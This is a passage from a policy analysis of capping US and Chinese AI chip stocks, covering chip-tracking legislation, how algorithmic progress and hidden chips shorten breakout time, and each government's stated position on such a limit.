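RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction, and says companies could build them today with proven technology. These data centres would protect an owner's models from foreign thieves. A deterrence regime needs some of the same equipment, but its task is harder because the owner may be the one trying to defeat the controls.

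### What American law would require

The United States may soon require its companies to track the AI chips they export. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century.

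The chip industry had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

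On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where Nvidia's chips are. The company also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports of advanced chips to American adversaries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter export controls.

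The Chip Security Act leaves much of the method to the Commerce Department. The House committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be a location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move incriminating items off the site before a predictable inspection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the chips.

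The Chip Security Act would do little to slow a breakout. It would cover chips that American companies send abroad, but not those in American data centres or those made in China. It also would not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill. That clause addresses Nvidia's complaint about back doors, but it also leaves out the kind of control that could enforce a licence.

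Two other proposals come closer to what a deterrence regime would need. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill of 2025 would have had the Commerce Department study tamper protection and ways to verify what chips are doing, measures it could then have made compulsory within two years. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports.

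## How long would a cap hold as algorithms improve and chips are hidden?

Caps and hardware controls apply to a state's chips, but breakout time also depends on *F*, the computation that the forbidden capability requires. *F* falls whenever researchers find a more efficient way to train a model, and the method can spread through a published paper without any chips changing hands. The illustrative case has so far held *F* at 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If *F* instead falls to a third of its value each year while the fleet stays frozen, the 55-day safety margin is gone after about five months, and a run that takes 145 days now will take 48 days after a year.

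Without the freeze, the fleet would also grow 2.6-fold a year, and the margin would last just under three months. The freeze therefore adds little more than two months. To keep the full margin, the state would have to retire two thirds of its chips every year, reducing the number it could divert from a million today to about 333,000 after one year and 37,000 after three.

### How fast the required computation falls

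Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training computation a model needs each year to reach the same capability. The improvement can come from better model design, better training data or better ways of refining a trained model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much computation to train as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU benchmark. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses such comparisons to estimate that the computation needed falls two- to fivefold a year.

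The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024 after studying language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, its 95 per cent range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at sixfold. It combines many tests into one capability score, then separates the effect of computation from the effect of better methods:

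score = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Among leading models, the quality of the methods (*b*) rose by 0.297 a year, and the amount the score rises with computation (*k*) averaged 0.168, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The range for this factor is 1 to 50, mainly because *k* comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. One generation alone implies fourfold progress and another twentyfold.

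The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly later developers can reduce the computation needed to match an existing capability. For each level of capability, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The essay forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 200-fold.

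Catching up is faster partly because latecomers can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The sixfold estimate excludes models that could be identified as distilled. The catch-up figures also cover only 2023 to 2025, when developers greatly improved how they refine models after pre-training.

A few unusual models also strongly affect the catch-up figures. At one level of capability, the fitted line falls 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable for this reason and noted that newer models may be tuned to the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and gave a forecast implying a 13-fold fall over the next year.

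The lower estimates are more relevant to a breakout, because nobody has reached the forbidden capability and so there is no stronger model to copy. The catch-up rate would matter once one state had succeeded and others tried to follow, or if an agreement were meant to stop people from reproducing an existing dangerous model. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold for all stages of training together, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

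| Yearly fall in required computation | Source | Time until the margin is gone with a frozen fleet | Yearly cut in the fleet needed to keep the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5 months | 67 per cent |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3 months | 83 per cent |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.5 months | 90 per cent |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2 months | 94 per cent |
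| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 6 weeks | 98 per cent |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, algorithmic progress eliminates the margin within half a year. A cap on chips alone cannot preserve warning time for long unless algorithmic progress is much slower than any of these estimates.

### Would a cap slow research?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress as well. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to train two leading open models, and estimated how much computing each method's inventors had used in their published experiments. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the methods. A quarter of them needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic.

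The hardware used for such experiments has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, a typical experiment will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A fleet frozen at two million H100s could still run 2,000 of these experiments at once. These hardware estimates are too low because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. But actual needs would have to be hundreds of times higher than estimated before a freeze at today's level left researchers short of chips.

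There is better evidence that progress depends on the size of training runs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

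Most of the gains the paper measured came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Some of the apparently steady progress from new methods may therefore come from older methods that help more as developers train larger models. That part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and it thinks better data explains this more easily. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that performed nearly as well as the best models despite restrictions on its developer's hardware.

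A freeze would probably slow progress somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. If it halved the pace, so that *F* fell about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, the margin in the illustrative case would last ten months instead of five. AI systems that can do research could cancel this benefit by running inference on the existing fleet to find new methods.

### Faster chips

A cap that counted devices instead of computing power would fail even sooner, because developers would gain from faster replacement chips as well as better algorithms. By Barnett's figures, Nvidia's H100 is just over three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100.

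An upgrade of that size to all the chips in the illustrative case would cut the run from 145 days to 45, and a year of threefold algorithmic progress would then cut it to 15. With 30 days for conversion, breakout would take 45 days. Counting chips in H100-equivalents accounts for the hardware upgrade but not the algorithmic progress, and it works only if inspectors know about every chip.

### Chips outside the inventory

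*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks and examines how well each would work as violations require less computation and smaller groups of chips become dangerous.

| Task | Last resort | Effect of a falling threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work | Cut the power to the data centre | More expensive, but still possible |
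| Keep new chips from leaving the monitored system | Halt production | Still possible until small secret factories can make useful chips |
| Find chips outside the system | None | Becomes impossible first |

Finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate for sites with room for at least 100 H100-equivalents is 10,000 to 30,000.

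They conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state does try, inspectors can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Some chips would probably be missing from the inventory on the first day. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

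The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and the size of the data centres. Even so, missing 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000 hidden.

The missing chips could include those smuggled into China, since smugglers keep few records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a government that had hidden no chips would then have trouble proving it.

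Secret production is less of a worry for now. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A hidden factory would be much larger than the data centres it supplied. Stealing chips in transit would be easier, but only many thefts would matter.

In the illustrative case, a hidden stock of chips matters little at first. Adding 100,000 hidden chips to the million the state can divert lets it finish the run about 13 days sooner. But the same chips become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve, and a hidden site built for the purpose needs no conversion.

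| Start of the hidden run | Length with 100,000 chips, if *F* falls threefold a year | Length if *F* falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 years | 4 years |
| After 1 year | 482 days | 145 days |
| After 2 years | 161 days | 14 days |
| After 3 years | 54 days | 1.4 days |

After about 27 months at the threefold rate, the hidden chips alone could finish the run within 120 days. From then on, no cap, however low, could preserve the required warning time. With 300,000 hidden chips, that point comes after 15 months.

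These times assume the hidden chips keep working. If a fifth of them failed each year and the state could not replace them, the 27 months would become about 34. The table also assumes a secret team could use the best methods, which is likely if researchers elsewhere keep publishing them.

The rival's problem is worse than the run times suggest, because its 60-day estimate for detection assumed that it was watching known data centres. It might never notice a hidden run, and shrinking the declared fleet would not make one easier to detect. Several small hidden sites could train one model together, as the experiments with distributed training showed, so a state would not need to risk building a large site.

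### Rules that tighten over time

An agreement could try to keep up with these changes by adjusting its limits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, warned that a fixed threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got cheaper to build. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a limit of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^24 in just over six years to stop the same models. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop that far in three years.

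The simplest adjustment is to cut the number of chips. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, breakout time in the illustrative case would fall from 175 days to 151, using up nearly half the margin. The state would have to retire a sixth of its divertible chips to restore that margin. Leaks of this size would have to be rare for this to work, since threefold annual progress is equivalent to six of them a year.

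Customers might lose less service than the fleet loses in computing power, because models also become more efficient to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate of about threefold a year, after adjusting prices for cheaper hardware. At that rate, a fleet cut by two thirds over a year could still deliver the same amount of AI service at today's quality. But it would have no capacity left for growth, and demand for Anthropic's models has recently been growing about fivefold a year.

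The authority that set the cap would also have to know how fast *F* was falling. If it cut the fleet by two thirds over a year because it expected threefold progress, and the true rate was tenfold, breakout at the end of that year would take 73 days instead of 175. The authority could not reliably detect the error, because both rates fall within the uncertainty of the published estimates and a secret project might have better methods than anyone had published.

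Reviewing the cap once a year would be too slow unless each cut were made in advance. With a frozen fleet and threefold algorithmic progress, the margin would run out seven months before the first review. To stay safe all year, the state would have to make the whole year's cut on the first day. Breakout time would then rise to about 464 days and fall to 175 by the next review.

Another option is to lower the permitted model level and destroy the weights of stronger models, so that a breakout has to start from a weaker model. The proposal modelled on the Iran deal favours this and treats it as a possible response to a serious leak. Destroying the weights would also stop competitors from distilling those models. But by the proposal's estimate, the best publicly available models are only six to eight months behind the leading private ones, and nobody can recall their weights once thousands of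 people have downloaded them.

A state also cannot prove that it has destroyed a private model. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. Developers routinely save many copies across many chips during training, and they could extract another from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. A deletion order would restrain law-abiding companies, but a rival planning for the worst would have to assume that the state had kept a copy.

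*The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some restrictions on research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview leading researchers and track where they work, which is feasible while fairly few people can advance the field. This monitoring would be harder if researchers moved to countries outside the agreement, and almost useless if AI systems did the research.

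Restrictions would have to be very effective for a freeze to last. The margin would survive a decade only if training efficiency improved by no more than about 5 per cent a year. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought regulators could at most slow research to half its present pace. Even then, the states would have to cut the fleet by about 42 per cent a year to keep the full margin.

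### Trading a stronger model for fewer chips

Governments could also trade limits on models against limits on chips. The Iran-style proposal suggests that allowing GPT-6 and *N* chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model, Fable 5.0, and 2*N* chips. Under the formula for breakout time, the run would take equally long in both cases only if starting from the weaker model doubled the computation still needed.

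Suppose first that starting from a permitted model saves a state only the computation already used to develop it. The stronger model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a state that starts from it needs another 5 × 10^27. The weaker model took half as much, so a state that starts from it needs 5.25 × 10^27, or 5 per cent more. If the agreement permitted only the weaker model, it could therefore allow 5 per cent more chips. Doubling the chips would cut breakout time to 106 days, less than the rival needs.

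On this accounting, the two-for-one trade works only if the stronger model is less than one doubling of total computation away from the forbidden capability. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one doubling equals two to three months of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. A cautious agreement would not permit a model that close to the forbidden capability.

But a stronger model can also help researchers find better methods, which is the proposal's main reason for limiting models. If four times the compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, twice the compute raises it by about 41 per cent. The trade then works if the weaker model is 41 per cent further from the forbidden capability, measured in months of research at the same pace. For example, the weaker model has to be 17 months away if the stronger one is 12 months away, but just over four months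 away if the stronger one is three months away.

The two-for-one rate is therefore plausible for some pairs of models but badly wrong for others. A given step down in model strength is worth more chips when the models are closer to the forbidden capability. Negotiators would have to estimate how close the models are without having seen that capability.

A state might also cheat on its half of the trade by secretly keeping the stronger model. It would then have both that model and twice the chips, and its breakout in the illustrative case would take 102 days instead of 175. An agreement based on the weaker model is therefore sound only if nobody has trained the stronger one yet. If someone has, governments that distrust each other would be safer permitting the stronger model and holding fewer chips.

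## Would the United States and China accept such a limit?

Export controls can limit a rival's imports, but only an agreement could cap the total AI computing power of both the United States and China. Each government would have to prefer that agreement to having no limit, and the two would start from very unequal positions.

China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The United States had about 10.7 million if total compute is split in the same proportions as the Carnegie Endowment's count of advanced clusters, which gives the United States about three quarters and China 14 per cent. These figures are rough because Carnegie counted clusters and not every chip, and both countries' stocks have probably grown since. But the gap is wide enough that moderate errors would not change which country would give up more.

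### What each side would give up

The state in the illustrative case, which owns two million chips and diverts half of them, resembles China. If the United States diverted half of its 10.7 million chips, it could finish the same run in 27 days and complete its breakout in 57 days. The table applies several caps to these stocks. In each case the rival needs 120 days to detect a breakout and respond.

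| Rule | American stock | Chinese stock | American breakout time | Chinese breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2025 level | 10.7 million | 2 million | 57 days | 175 days |
| Cut of 70 per cent for both | 3.2 million | 0.6 million | 120 days | About 510 days |
| Equal ceiling of 3.2 million | 3.2 million | Up to 3.2 million | 120 days | 120 days or more |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 175 days | 175 days |

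Under a freeze, neither country would have to scrap any chips, but only the United States would get enough warning. China would have 57 days to stop an American breakout, less than half of what it needs. Without a freeze, China's position would get worse. If the American stock of chips grew at the worldwide rate for a year, an American breakout would then take only about 40 days. China might therefore accept a freeze to avoid falling further behind, but it still couldn't deter the United States.

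To give China 120 days' warning of an American breakout, the United States would have to retire about 70 per cent of its chips. If both countries made that cut, the United States would lose 7.5 million chips and China 1.4 million. The United States would gain little, because it already has enough warning of a Chinese breakout, and China would keep its fivefold disadvantage. An equal ceiling of 3.2 million chips would be better for China, because it would require the same American cut but let China add 1.2 million chips. China might have to import many of them, since its chip output is at most 4 per cent of America's.

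China would favour a per-person limit, which would allow it about four times as many chips as the United States. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that.

Washington could also reject all of these rules and rely on its existing export controls, which limit China's stock but not the American one. An agreement would therefore have to offer it something more, such as inspections of Chinese chip factories and data centres. China might accept inspections in exchange for permission to import chips up to an equal ceiling. The United States could also offer to make its data centres slower to convert instead of having fewer chips. If conversion took 93 days instead of 30, China would have its 120 days even under a freeze, but nobody has shown that a hardware control can delay conversion that long.

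The two governments would probably disagree about timing as well. If the American and Chinese shares of compute move towards the 80 and 8 per cent that Plan A assumes before its deal, a late freeze would fix the ratio at ten to one, instead of about five to one under an early freeze. China would therefore do better with an early freeze, and the United States has a reason to wait.

### Chips in allied countries and rented chips

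Carnegie's shares put about 11 per cent of the world's advanced clusters outside both countries, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the same ratio. China would want to count clusters in US-allied countries as American. At present, even if Washington could use all 1.6 million and diverted half of the combined stock, an American breakout would take 54 days instead of 57. But if each country were capped at 3.2 million, the same chips would cut the time from 120 days to about 90. A stricter cap would therefore require more third countries to join.

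Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The US Commerce Department took steps on 16 November 2026 to restrict their access to overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American negotiators would probably want to count rented chips towards China's limit. But these chips are less useful for a breakout than chips inside China, because the host government can order the data centre to cut off the customer. This is much faster than sabotage, provided somebody notices what the customer is doing.

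Each government would benefit from a rule that counted chips only toward the quota of the country where they are located. American companies' data centres abroad would not count toward the American quota, and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad would not count toward China's. But each government would object to the other having the same exemption.

### The arms-control objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such bargain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that counting and capping suit weapons but not a general-purpose capability, since one model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with protein design in the evening with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, model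 weights or engineering talent. Dodge and Hochberg say that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

The example is a good objection to rules about what chips may do, but a weaker one to a cap on how many chips a country has, because a cap limits the fleet however it is used. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced hardware, cloud access and manufacturing tools, which would also require governments to track chips. They acknowledge that current controls leak, and cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. A negotiated cap would have the same leaks, although it might come with inspectors inside China.

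They also argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it and the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. But by their own account, the other parties to Versailles knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. Better monitoring would not have solved that problem, and a deterrence regime would face it too. American compliance is not certain either, since the United States left the Iran deal before inspectors found Iran exceeding its limits.

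Their strongest point is that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. An equal ceiling would help China catch up, but a freeze would not, at least in hardware, unless China hid chips that better algorithms later made dangerous. How much a cap helps China therefore depends on which rule the two sides choose and how long it lasts.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible instead. According to the theory behind MAIM, that is the behaviour most likely to provoke sabotage. Their strategy is safe only if China is unable or unwilling to attack American data centres, and they do not examine whether this is true.

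### Why agreement might be possible now

Each government would benefit from knowing that the other could not achieve a decisive capability without warning. A cap that gave both enough warning would also reduce the pressure on each to act on weak evidence. But each might also want to keep the option of a fast breakout for itself. The United States would give up more under a cap because it could break out faster.

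Another argument is that the companies involved are few enough for governments to summon each chief executive individually. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the chips and models at the frontier. By contrast, he counts 50,000 exporters behind the trade that American controls failed to restrain in 2019. He expects this advantage to disappear as Chinese companies sell AI services in more countries and developers release strong models that anyone can download.

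Andrade wants audits of large training runs, tests for dangerous capabilities and a channel for reporting incidents. The two dozen organisations are the right organisations to cover with those measures, but a cap would also have to cover the cloud companies and others that own most AI chips. For a cap, it matters more that chip production depends on a few suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML.

The location of these suppliers makes a cap easier to enforce against China than against the United States. If China broke the agreement, Washington could ask its partners to stop supplying it, but Beijing has no comparable way to cut off American companies. China would therefore want another guarantee, perhaps inspectors at the factories that supply both countries.

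This concentration may not last, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, and that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that American controls work. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the supply advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. They treat this as a reason to use the advantage against China while it lasts, but it is also a reason to negotiate while the United States still has something to offer.

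A large cut would fail one of Andrade's own tests. Drawing on the political scientist William Norris, he argues that economic pressure cannot make a state give up something it considers vital, so a demand has to be small enough for the other side to accept. An incident hotline easily meets that condition, but asking the United States to retire 70 per cent of its AI chips does not.

### The danger before a cap takes effect

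A cap announced in advance gives both sides a reason to buy chips before it starts. Suppose the two governments agree in January that each country's ceiling will equal its stock at the end of December. If both stocks grew at the current worldwide rate in the meantime, Chinese breakout time would fall from 175 days to 86 and American breakout time from 57 to about 40. The actual times would probably be shorter, because each country could permanently raise its ceiling by buying extra chips before the deadline.

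Basing the ceiling on each country's stock at a past date would remove this incentive. But the governments would then have to agree how many chips each had on that date, and Epoch AI could not trace more than a fifth of leading AI chips to an owner. Each side would want a high figure for its own stock and a low one for its rival's. The governments could instead write fixed numbers into the agreement and require both sides to retire any excess, but they might keep buying chips while they negotiated the numbers.

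A ceiling based on the stock at the end of December would also reward an attack in the weeks before. If China disabled half of the American chips, the American ceiling would fall from 10.7 million chips to about 5.4 million and stay there. Without a cap, the United States could replace the lost chips in about nine months at the current growth rate. Setting the ceiling at a fixed number and giving each country the right to replace destroyed chips would remove this benefit.

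A side that expected the limit to leave it permanently exposed would still have a reason to attack. Under a freeze at the 2025 level, China could not rely on stopping an American breakout once it had begun, so it might prefer to strike earlier. But China has that reason to strike even without a freeze, and a government that dislikes a proposed limit can refuse to sign it, which is far less dangerous than starting a conflict.

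The risk may be greater while the two sides are making cuts. If the United States had retired millions of chips and then discovered that China had hidden some of its own, it might fear that it would lose the rest of its advantage by waiting. Cutting in stages, with an inspection after each one, would limit how much either side could lose this way, but it would also delay the point at which China had enough warning.

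### What the two governments have said

Official talks have covered accidents and testing, not the number of chips. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange to take place by November, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), had the same content but used the term "artificial intelligence".

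On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them. He wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That goal matters for deterrence because a government that could ask about a suspicious sign might avoid acting on a false alarm. But a state attempting a breakout could lie through the same channel.

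President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

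The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet UDN. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result, and it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

The US government's public position is hard to reconcile with a cap. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He also called for care and said the technology had "some bad elements".

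Beijing has called for international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But China strongly opposes American limits on its compute. On 1 December 2026 its Commerce Ministry condemned the American rules on remote access to overseas chips as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. Beijing could see a freeze at present levels as a permanent version of the same policy.

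None of these statements proposes a ceiling on both countries' computing power. Either government could have raised one in private, but their public positions make that unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

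Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both countries would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to disclose to each other. A cap would require them to disclose far more, including the location of chips in military data centres.

### Support for pacing is not support for a cap

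AI companies have been more willing than the American government to discuss slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also suggested they would support managing the pace, according to a policy plan by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

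IFP considers the word "pacing" vague and proposes a narrower meaning. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed a set threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work, new applications or serving customers. The total number of chips could keep growing. IFP also wants Congress to ensure that companies have enough electricity and can build data centres in the United States, and it warns against broad bans on building them.

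A company has commercial reasons to prefer moving chips from research to customers over accepting a cap. The move could raise its revenue, and it would not fall behind its competitors if they had to do the same. A cap would limit its sales and could stop it from using data centres it had already agreed to pay for. A chief executive's support for pacing is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a limit on commercial capacity.

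Pacing and capping also affect different parts of breakout time. If a company moved half a million chips from research to inference, the state could still divert them all in a breakout. But slower research would delay new training methods, so the computation needed for the forbidden capability would fall more slowly and a cap would remain effective for longer.

Pacing and a cap would both need checks on what happens inside data centres. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue with Beijing to prepare these checks, and that American agencies and companies build a fully verifiable data centre to test them. Neither step would commit the United States or China to fewer chips, so both are easier to accept than a cap.
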